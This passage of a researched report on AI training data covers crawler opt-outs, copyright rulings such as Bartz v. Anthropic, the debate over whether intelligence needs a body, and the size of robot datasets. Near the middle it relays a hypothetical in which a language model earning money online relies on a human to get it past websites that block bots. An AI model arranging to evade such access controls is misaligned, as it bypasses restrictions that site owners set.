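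*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains back to 2016. The domains came from the open training sets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. A token counted as restricted if its domain completely blocked at least one of a set of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives. The restricted share of tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% within a year.

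This measure overstates what any single developer lost. Among C4's largest domains, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, while those that blocked Meta held 4.1%. Terms of service restricted far more text, 45% of C4, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore them.

Later counts use different units, so they don't form a single trend. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites and a separate list of news outlets. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, covers about 500 publishers. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, published its own figure in September 2026.

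| Source | Date | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from domains that block at least one AI crawler | 5–7% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million sites that block GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top thousand sites that block GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | News outlets that block GPTBot | 34.2% |
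| IPTC | 2026 | Publishers that block GPTBot | 38.1% |
| Cloudflare | September 2026 | Website owners who restrict AI training | 17% |

Reliable news outlets are more likely to block crawlers than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets with a high rating for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with a low rating. But they found no decline in the educational quality of the open web collection FineWeb. The share of its text good enough for FineWeb-Edu was 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards.

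A new restriction does not remove copies that crawlers have already made. Over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl from the same pages by August 2025. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers chose to remove text from sites that had since opted out, but robots.txt gives a site no way to make developers do this.

Compliance with robots.txt is uneven. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites one of the same studies as finding that crawlers obey stricter instructions less. According to PPC Land, OpenAI holds that robots.txt may not apply to programs that fetch a page because a chatbot user asked about it, while Anthropic says its own programs respect the file in such cases. If a developer trains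 on users' conversations, text fetched this way could end up in its training data even if the site had blocked its training crawler.

### Blocking by networks

Cloudflare can refuse to deliver a page, which makes its blocks harder to ignore than a robots.txt file. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, say over 20% of web domains use its network. The company began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, when many publishers felt they got too little in return for being crawled. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figures from that summer. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent back, OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700, and Anthropic's fetched 73,000.

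Crawlers that collect pages for both search and training are harder to deal with. Lee and Becker announced in July 2026 that sites blocking training would soon block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers too. That could have removed those sites from search results, and Cloudflare changed the plan before it took effect on September 15. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* explains that sites can now admit these crawlers for search and add a request in robots.txt not to train on the pages. Microsoft did not yet support that request. Cloudflare can block GPTBot, but a site that admits Google's crawler has to trust Google to keep its pages out of training.

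The recommended settings for new sites are also less restrictive than the 2025 default. They disallow training on sites with advertising and allow it on all others.

Some publishers sell access to their articles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, and attribute this to licensing agreements.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

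American copyright law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative use, is more likely to be fair.

Lee (2025), in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win for AI labs*, quotes the court's account of how Anthropic got its books. In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from another pirate library. Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, stripped off the bindings and scanned the pages. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued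 the company in August 2024.

On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", and that scanning purchased books was also fair use. But he held that Anthropic had infringed the authors' rights by keeping over seven million pirated copies in a central library. A trial over those copies was due that December. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, the potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

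Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The judge overruled objections that the amount was too small. She awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. About 350 authors opted out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), and some of them have filed their own suits.

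The $3,000 is compensation for piracy, not a license fee, but as the price of a 100,000-word book, or about 133,000 tokens, it would come to a little over two cents a token. At that rate, the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3 would cost about $800 billion. Alsup's ruling allows a far cheaper option, because a developer who buys a copy needs no license. If buying and scanning a used book cost $20, seven million books would cost $140 million. They would hold a little under a trillion tokens, far less than the 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens of usable public text.

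### Later rulings and European law

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit over Meta's Llama models. But Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes Chhabria's warning that authors with better evidence might win by showing that AI-written books dilute the market for their own. Neither ruling binds other courts.

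The developer lost in what appears to be the first appeals court ruling on AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to compete with Westlaw, the legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. After Thomson Reuters refused it a license, ROSS trained a search tool on memos based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that the tool served the same purpose as Westlaw and ROSS could have used the freely available court opinions. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not decide the chatbot cases.

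It could still affect them, because the court counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the California decisions. Alsup held that copyright law does not entitle authors to such a market, and Chhabria considered the argument circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission. The firm suggests that lost fees may matter only after a court has found the use was not transformative.

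The combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York are still pending. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a summary from an automated newsroom, reports that OpenAI asked the court on September 4 to declare pretraining on news articles fair use, and that the court had not ruled by November 5.

The European Union relies on opt-outs. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable, so a robots.txt file that is only a request in the United States may have legal force in Europe. IPTC counts at least ten technical ways to opt out, which sometimes conflict. Only nine of the publishers it checked had posted a tdmrep.json file, a format designed with the European rule in mind. About half of the publishers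 blocked no AI crawlers.

### Text that was never public

Search engines can't reach most of the 3,100 trillion tokens in Villalobos and colleagues' estimate. Printed books are probably the easiest private source to use, since under Alsup's ruling an American developer only has to buy them.

Private messages are much harder to use as training data. A messaging company may hold the text, but one user's consent does not cover the other people in the conversation or those they write about. Deleting names would not be enough, because the remaining details can identify someone and a model can memorize and repeat them. Services with end-to-end encryption have no readable copy to hand over.

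Company records show how people do office work, including unpublished drafts and corrections. A company could license these records, but it would first have to deal with its employees' personal information and its duty to keep clients' information confidential. It may also not want to sell. A reader replying to Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data* argues that large companies will insist that AI developers keep none of their data, because sharing it would give away their advantage over competitors. The reader would prefer models that learn on the job and leave what they learn with the customer. That would avoid the access problem, but it requires models that can keep learning from a single company's data.

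Developers already hold logs of how people use their models. These are valuable because they show where a user corrected an answer or gave up. Training on them requires terms that users have accepted and a legal basis under privacy law, and contracts with business customers may forbid it. Recordings of employees' screens would show steps that documents leave out, but employees may find it hard to refuse an employer, and their screens also show other people's messages. (Filming in homes raises a similar problem of consent.)

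### DePue's forecast of data spending

DePue predicts that AI developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He estimates that they now spend about $7 billion a year with outside vendors. He thinks the internet was a one-time supply of free data that is nearly used up, and that developers are also running short of hard reinforcement learning tasks, so they will have to license private collections and pay experts to create new data.

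Spending would have to grow fourteenfold to go from $7 billion to $100 billion. If the $7 billion is for 2026, spending would have to nearly double every year. That is fast but not absurd, since by one estimate leading developers have budgeted over $10 billion for RL environments in 2026.

DePue's reason for expecting it is weaker. He argues that developers should invest equally in data and compute because the two are equally important. Scaling laws describe how many tokens a model needs, not what they cost. Web text, for example, has been essential and nearly free. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were investing up to $700 billion in infrastructure in 2026, a hundred times DePue's figure for data. Even $100 billion for data would be only a seventh of that.

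At the settlement's price of $3,000 a book, $100 billion would buy about 4.4 trillion tokens, an eighth of Qwen3's training set. The same sum would buy 50 million RL tasks at $2,000 each. Spending on this scale makes sense only if small amounts of expert data are worth far more than ordinary text. DePue thinks they are, because the last 1% of a job can determine whether a system automates all of it. That may be true of some jobs, but a developer would still have to know which data were missing.

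He also claims that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software if they had equally good training data. Nobody has shown this. Software also has easy-to-run tests that can grade a model's work, and accounting records would not provide those.

DePue's best point is that even a perfectly efficient learner cannot learn facts that nobody recorded. He is less convincing when he argues for planning around current methods because progress in sample efficiency is slow and unpredictable. Better methods could reduce the amount of data developers need, though they might also make each dataset worth more.

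### Who pays and what models miss

Restrictions on public text seem to affect who pays and who can compete more than they affect models' general abilities. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained one model on FineWeb-Edu and another on the 92% of it that remained after they removed sites blocking AI crawlers as of January 2025. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the filtered dataset averaged 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%. They think other sites had republished much of the same information.

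This experiment could not reveal a shortage, because both models were trained on the same number of tokens and other pages replaced the blocked ones. But the scaling calculation suggests that the shortage would be small. If compute grows fivefold a year and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant, losing 8% of the stock means that the rest would be fully used about five weeks sooner. Losing 45%, the share of C4 under restrictive terms of service, would make that about nine months.

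A large developer can also afford to settle many disputes. Anthropic's settlement equals about two weeks of its computing spending in the third quarter of 2026. A university or a startup could not afford that, and Longpre and colleagues warn that the restrictions will affect academic and non-commercial research too. ROSS, which could not get a license, no longer operates.

In specialized fields, lack of access to data can limit what a model learns. Fan and colleagues continued training a model that had seen no blocked text, and found that adding the blocked medical sites improved its medical knowledge. The effect could be larger for skills people use mainly inside companies, because there may be no public substitute for the private records, and a developer can buy those records only if the company is willing to sell.

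## Whether general intelligence needs a body or senses

Developers can buy, or get permission to use, only data that someone has recorded. People know a great deal about the physical world that they have never written down, such as how hard to grip an egg. Some researchers think AI cannot become generally intelligent until it learns such things through senses or a body. Yann LeCun's best-known argument for this view compares a language model with a small child.

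### The four-year-old and the language model

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a set of slides for a lecture at Brown University, assumes that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers, and he takes each fiber to carry about 1 byte a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 1 = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

For the language model, he assumes 30 trillion tokens of text at 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to finish it. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in slightly more data through the eyes than a large language model gets from text.

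Two years earlier, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) put the child's total at 50 times the model's. LeCun assumed 10 bytes a second per fiber and a training set of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each. He has since cut the bandwidth tenfold and raised the amount of text 4.5-fold, which lowers the ratio from 58 to 1.3. His slides from September 2025 already used the lower bandwidth (LeCun, 2025).

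The lower bandwidth is closer to what biologists have measured. A LessWrong essay that checks the 2024 calculation cites Koch and colleagues (2006), who recorded from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibers, or 1.25 bytes a second per fiber. The essay's calculation adds only 20% for the second eye, because both eyes see much the same scene. The table applies these assumptions to a four-year-old.

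| Assumed bandwidth | Visual data by age four, in bytes | Ratio to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes a second per fiber (LeCun, 2024) | 11.5 × 10^14 | 12.8 |
| 1.25 bytes, both eyes counted in full | 1.44 × 10^14 | 1.6 |
| 1 byte (LeCun, 2025 and 2026) | 1.15 × 10^14 | 1.3 |
| 1.25 bytes, second eye adding 20% | 0.86 × 10^14 | 0.96 |

All of these except LeCun's old assumption put the child and the model within a factor of two of each other. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the images that today's models train on.

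### Bytes and information

A byte count measures storage, and the same information can take up very different amounts of storage. The LessWrong author estimates that a token of text takes 16 bits to store but carries only about 4 bits of information, because much of it is predictable. On that basis, a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as a training set of 40 trillion tokens, compared with about four times as much when measured by storage. But the author's figure for vision ignores redundancy over longer periods. A child who spends a morning in one room sees nearly the same walls for hours, so the real information ratio could be much lower.

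An example in LeCun's slides shows how little a byte count can mean. An Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors, each measured 5,000 times a second. At two bytes per reading, ten 10-hour flights produce 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, as much as his whole text corpus. Those logs might help an airline maintain its engines, but nobody would expect a model trained on them to know as much about the world as one trained on the text.

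In a 2024 interview with LeCun (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Lex Fridman raised a related objection. He suggested that language is already highly compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun replied that language only approximates what people perceive and imagine, and that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world. Each point seems right for some subjects. Written sources cover contract law thoroughly because lawyers work in writing, while a written description of how to tie a shoelace leaves out most of what the fingers do.

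The calculation also gives little support to the claim that developers need more robots and sensors. LeCun notes in his slides that people upload about 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, which is as long as a four-year-old has been awake. V-JEPA 2, a video model he helped develop at Meta, trained on a million hours, over 60 times as much. Developers have long had as much video as a child sees, and LeCun's complaint is that current methods learn badly from it. He also told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that it "could be simulated".

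### What LeCun proposes instead

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that this makes predicting video at the pixel level hopeless. If a camera pans across a room, nothing in the earlier frames reveals which painting hangs on the next wall. A model trained to predict the pixels anyway tends to produce a blurry average of the possibilities.

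His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns the input into a set of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, takes the representation of part of a scene and predicts the representation of the rest. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the texture of a carpet, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them. The main danger is collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same numbers for every input. The predictions are then perfect, but the representations carry no information about the input, so researchers add a training objective that keeps them informative.

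Some evidence supports this approach. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as one in which an object vanishes. Models that predicted representations could do this, even after training on only about a week of video. The language models with image input and the models that predicted pixels were closer to chance. This supports LeCun's criticism of pixel prediction, but it also shows that a model can learn some physics by watching video, without a body.

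LeCun left Meta to pursue these ideas at his own company, AMI Labs. Investors put in $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, says the company's models are trained mainly on visuals. LeCun said in Paris in July that the near-term uses are industrial, such as controlling factories and engines, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

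The approach remains unproven as a route to general AI. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, an Arabic report relaying a September 2026 TechCrunch report, says that AMI Labs is still doing research and has disclosed no product plans. LeCun says in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) that within five years people might "at the very best" be convinced that the field is on a good path to human-level intelligence.

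### Learning by acting

A system that only watches video, no matter how much, may see that the lights come on whenever someone enters a room, but it cannot test whether the door, the person or the switch is responsible. A system that can press the switch can test this immediately. Many people who favor embodiment think humans learn cause and effect through such experiments, repeated throughout childhood.

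Experience of the world makes people faster at learning new tasks. In an experiment described in the LessWrong post, Dubey and colleagues (2018) removed familiar cues from a simple platform game. In some versions they replaced recognizable objects with plain blocks, disguised the ladders and ledges, or turned the game on its side. When they hid the main visual cues about objects all at once, people took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two. Most of these changes had little effect on an AI that had learned a smaller version of the game from scratch, because it had no prior knowledge that keys open doors or that spikes hurt. However, a system could also learn that keys open doors from text or pictures, so the experiment does not show that this knowledge has to come through a body.

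In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that combining text, images and sound in one model will not produce general intelligence, and that developers should start from interaction with an environment. In a well-known experiment, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello formed an internal record of the board. Spiegel replies that Othello is a game of symbols that people can play with pen and paper, but they cannot sweep a floor that way. This is a good reason not to infer physical skill from success at Othello. It is a much weaker objection to models that do office work, because spreadsheets, contracts and computer programs also consist of symbols. Spiegel's definition of general AI includes physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot, so much of his conclusion follows from the definition.

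Tan and Jaiswal argue that only real-world success would convince most researchers that a system has reached AGI, because there is no accepted, objective test for it. They may be right about what a system must demonstrate, but this doesn't settle what data it must learn from. A developer could train a model entirely on text, video and simulation, then prove its abilities by having it operate a robot.

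### Internal bodily states

A paper published in *Neuron* in April 2026 places more weight on what happens inside the body. McNulty (2026) describes the argument in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, a University of Southern California news article. Akila Kadambi and her colleagues from the university, UCLA and Google DeepMind say that people rely on signals about their internal state as well as on their senses. If a dinner guest asks where the salt is, the host works out what the guest wants, locates the salt relative to their own body and plans a hand movement. Hunger, fatigue and pain also give people reasons to avoid risks. Kadambi says that today's AI systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives".

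Her example of a failure is a display of moving dots that trace the joints of a walking person. People recognize the walker easily, while AI systems may mistake the dots for a constellation. This shows a weakness in perception, but not that the lack of a body caused it. Few such displays appear in ordinary training data, so a fair test would first train a model on them, or on more video of people moving.

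The team's proposal does not require robots either. They say that AI needs to simulate better how internal states regulate reasoning and behavior, but does not have to copy human neurobiology. A developer could try this in software, for example by giving an agent a limited supply of simulated energy and penalizing it for running out. An experiment could then show whether this makes the model more careful, as the team hopes.

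### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan take a position between these camps, arguing that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. They define intelligence by four abilities: having a goal, predicting what will happen, understanding causes and learning from experience. They think all of these except prediction need grounding, since language models became very good at prediction from text alone. A system that only manipulates symbols has no reason to prefer one state of the world to another, and it cannot discover causes unless its actions have consistent effects. But those effects can occur in a digital environment.

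On this account, much of current AI training already provides some grounding. Ma and Narayanan count human ratings of a model's answers as an external source of value. They also cite research in which language models improved when given tools and feedback. When a model in a coding environment edits a program and the tests fail, it has acted on something outside its own text and received the result. It can learn which changes break software this way, though nothing about friction or weight.

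To illustrate what a digital intelligence could do, they imagine a language model told to earn a certain amount of money online. It looks for work, writes and sells small programs, and keeps using whichever methods pay best. A cooperative human transfers the money, passes identity checks and gets the model past websites that block bots. The model depends on a person's body and legal identity for these steps, but it must come up with all the ideas itself. The example still supports their main point because the model does not learn from the steps the human performs.

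Their case that intelligence does not need a body is stronger than their case that every intelligent system needs grounding. For the first claim, they only have to show that a bodiless system can have all four abilities. The second depends on assuming that their list of abilities is complete and that no definition of intelligence treats prediction alone as sufficient. They derive the list from five published definitions, so someone who starts from others may reach a different conclusion.

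They also concede much to the other side on practical questions. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because building a rich and consistent digital world is difficult. They accept that a model could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, but think that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" to get it. They reply that a system can be intelligent without physical intuition, which is reasonable for a system that works at a computer but doesn't help someone who wants a robot that can cook.

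### People born without sight or hearing

Byrnes points out that deafblind people and people born blind are basically as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly depend on the missing sense. This is hard to reconcile with arguments based on the volume of sensory data, since by his estimate over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual and over 99.5% is visual or auditory. He says that he did not double-check these numbers and that researchers dispute how to calculate them.

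If Byrnes's estimate is roughly right, a child born blind takes in about a hundredth of the data that a sighted child does. With LeCun's figure for vision, that would be just over 10^12 bytes by the age of four, a little more than 1% of the language model's training text in his comparison. Yet people do not conclude that the blind child is less intelligent than a sighted one.

The abilities of blind and deafblind people show only that intelligence can develop without vast amounts of visual data. These people still have bodies, and they touch things, move around and perceive the effects of their actions through the senses they have. They also have human brains, which evolution shaped over a very long time, and nobody knows how much experience an artificial system would need to make up for lacking that. Byrnes himself thinks existing methods fall short of the brain. He argues that no current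 algorithm could learn to drive a car in 30 hours after spending 18 years in virtual worlds, books and videos.

### Training models on a child's share of data

Researchers have also studied how much a model can learn from the data one child receives. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly ordinary neural network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with transcripts of what people said to the child. The network learned to match images from the video with the words spoken at about the same time.

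Given a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67%. The network trained on the child's recordings scored only about 35% when the pictures came from outside those recordings and showed objects on a plain background.

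The network learned quite a lot from its 61 hours, which are less than half a percent of LeCun's 16,000. It had no body and never acted, but it benefited indirectly from the child's body, because the child chose where to look and picked things up. Footage from a camera fixed to a wall of the same house would probably have taught it less. The network learned mainly the names of visible things, which is a small part of what a two-year-old can do.

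BabyLM, a competition that started in 2023, sets a similar test for text. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what the organizers estimate a child has heard by age 13. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on roughly 270,000 times as many. Warstadt and colleagues' *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that, on the competition's tests of grammar and basic language understanding, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a model can learn a good deal of English grammar from a child's amount of text without seeing or touching anything. But it doesn't get a child's knowledge of the world from those words, and it can't do an adult's job.

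The second competition had a track in which models could learn from images as well as text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu et al., 2024) reports that no entry in that track outperformed the organizers' own baseline models. If children learn language so efficiently because of their senses, adding pictures does not reproduce the effect. The missing ingredient might be interaction, or something about the brain that more data would not supply.

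### Spatial reasoning

Models that take in images have often done poorly at spatial reasoning. Yang and colleagues (*Thinking in Space*, 2024) showed models videos of indoor rooms and asked about distances, directions and routes. People answered about 79% correctly and the best model about 45%. Asking the models to reason step by step in words did not improve their scores, but having them make a map of the room helped them judge distances.

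The models in that test are now two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 can do. The result about maps is more useful because it suggests that the models had taken in some of the necessary information from the video but did not organize it well when they reasoned in words. A body might help a system learn to organize spatial information, but so might training on spatial puzzles or keeping an explicit map. Any of these would meet the needs of people who design rooms or plan routes at a computer.

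### What models did in 2026

LeCun's slides show how quickly the evidence about language models has changed. In March 2024, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as search engines among the things they are not good for. In April 2026, he opened by asking why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear the dinner table. He still thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he no longer lists several of the failures he once cited.

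Three sets of results bear on whether general intelligence needs a body or senses. They come from models whose developers do not publish all their training data, so outsiders cannot rule out some use of robot recordings, but the known data consists of text, images and digital practice tasks.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the original 50. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

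ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing intelligence as LeCun defines it, the ability to solve new problems with little or no training. It puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, where it has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of the environments, but the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra reached 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects each model to the games. It reached 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in its context. The same model gained 37 points by handling its memory better, without any new data about the world.

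The evaluation organization METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. GPT-4, released in 2023, had an estimate of about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimates 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that its tasks cannot measure such long times reliably.

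The software results also tell against a mathematical argument in LeCun's 2024 slides. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and a model can't recover from a mistake, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun called this problem unfixable without a major redesign. But a coding model can recover by running its program, reading the error message and correcting the line, so a long task does not have to fail just because it contains many tokens.

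### Which versions of the claim survive

These results most directly weaken the claim that today's methods need large amounts of physical data to reach high ability in work at a computer. Models have progressed to research-level mathematics and day-long programming tasks without any known contribution from robots, and have learned the rules of new games by acting in software. Anyone who still holds this version of the claim would need to explain which part of computer work will require physical data, and why such data has not been needed so far. Designing machinery or judging whether a building plan is practical could be such work.

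The results do not prove that digital data are enough for every computer-based job. All three tests have answers that a program can check, while most jobs involve colleagues, unclear goals and work that is hard to grade. Astra also remained much worse than people at learning new games on the standard harness. But more robots would not obviously fix any of these problems, since a model that deals badly with colleagues, for example, needs better practice at working with them.

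A benchmark cannot refute the claim that nothing without a body could be truly intelligent, because someone who believes this can accept every score and reply that skill is not understanding. If defended this way, the claim is little help in predicting which jobs AI will be able to do. These tests also don't settle the more modest claim that physical data would help, because none of them compares robot data with other ways of spending the same money.

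LeCun's question about the dinner table still applies to physical work. Solving a mathematics problem gives a model no practice at lifting a wet glass, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that video leaves out the sense of touch that such work depends on. A language model's knowledge of what belongs in a dishwasher may help a robot, but the robot also has to learn the movements from some kind of data.

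## How much data robots have and how much they seem to need

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperation recordings he knew of contained about one year of robot work. At that rate, he concludes, it would take 100,000 years to get a robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized set of robot data. He does not expect the wait to be that long, and uses the figure to argue for faster ways of getting data.

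Goldberg gives neither a word count nor a reading speed, but ordinary values produce a similar result. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11.25 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes

11.25 × 10^12/250 = 4.5 × 10^10 minutes = 750 million hours

or about 86,000 years without sleep. Goldberg's rounder figure of 100,000 years is 876 million hours. (LeCun's estimate of 400,000 years is higher mainly because he assumed twice as much text and a nine-hour reading day.)

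The figure measures how much text language developers use, not how much data a robot needs. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which would take about 205,000 years to read, but enlarging the training set did not put robots further behind. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or 15 million hours of reading. If robotics only had to match GPT-3, the target would be nearly 60 times smaller than Goldberg's.

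Goldberg himself thinks 100,000 years may be too low. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says training robots is much more complex than training language models, so it will take much more data. That would follow if a robot had to learn everything from robot data, but most developers no longer train robots that way.

### What a model learns from robot recordings

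Many of today's robot models are vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the term to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google built RT-2 by taking a model that could already handle text and images and training it to output robot actions. In one test, researchers asked the robot to move a can of Coke to a photo of Taylor Swift, and it did. She did not appear in the robot data, so the model must have recognized her from its internet training data.

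A model therefore only has to learn from robot recordings which movements to make given what the cameras show, not what a can looks like or what "move" means. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh et al., 2026) describes how this works for a robot with two arms. The model receives three camera images, 14 numbers describing the joint positions, and an instruction. It outputs target joint positions for the next 30 time steps, which is one second of movement. Training works much as it does for text, except that the model predicts the movements recorded during teleoperation instead of the next token. This is called imitation learning or behavior cloning.

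An hour of robot work is not comparable to an hour of reading. A person reads about 20,000 tokens in an hour, while a robot recorded 30 times a second produces 108,000 time steps, or about 1.5 million joint readings, not counting images. But a joint barely moves in a thirtieth of a second, so most readings are easy to predict from the previous ones. The recordings are also more repetitive than reading. In the collection that Allshire and colleagues released, the average recording lasts 95 seconds, so an hour contains about 38 attempts, often at the same few tasks.

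Some of this suggests that robots need more hours of data than Goldberg's figure, and some suggests that they need fewer. A language model has to learn law, chemistry and French from text, while a robot model can start from a model already trained on those subjects. Nobody has measured how many hours of reading are as useful for training as an hour of robot work, and the answer would probably differ from task to task.

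### How large the known collections are

Early collections were measured in episodes, or recorded attempts at a task, rather than hours. Google's RT-1 (2022) learned from about 130,000 episodes that 13 robots recorded over 17 months. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many laboratories, has over a million episodes. According to *FineART* (2026), it consists mainly of short tasks in which a single arm picks something up and puts it down.

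Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K in June 2026 and call it the largest open collection of teleoperation recordings. It has 3,553 hours of recordings in 134,806 episodes. That is about as many episodes as RT-1 had, but these involve two arms and 195 tasks, including folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets. Combining collections doesn't add many hours. *MM-ABC* (2026) describes a training set drawn from 12 datasets and 17 types of robot, which came to 5,166 hours after cleaning.

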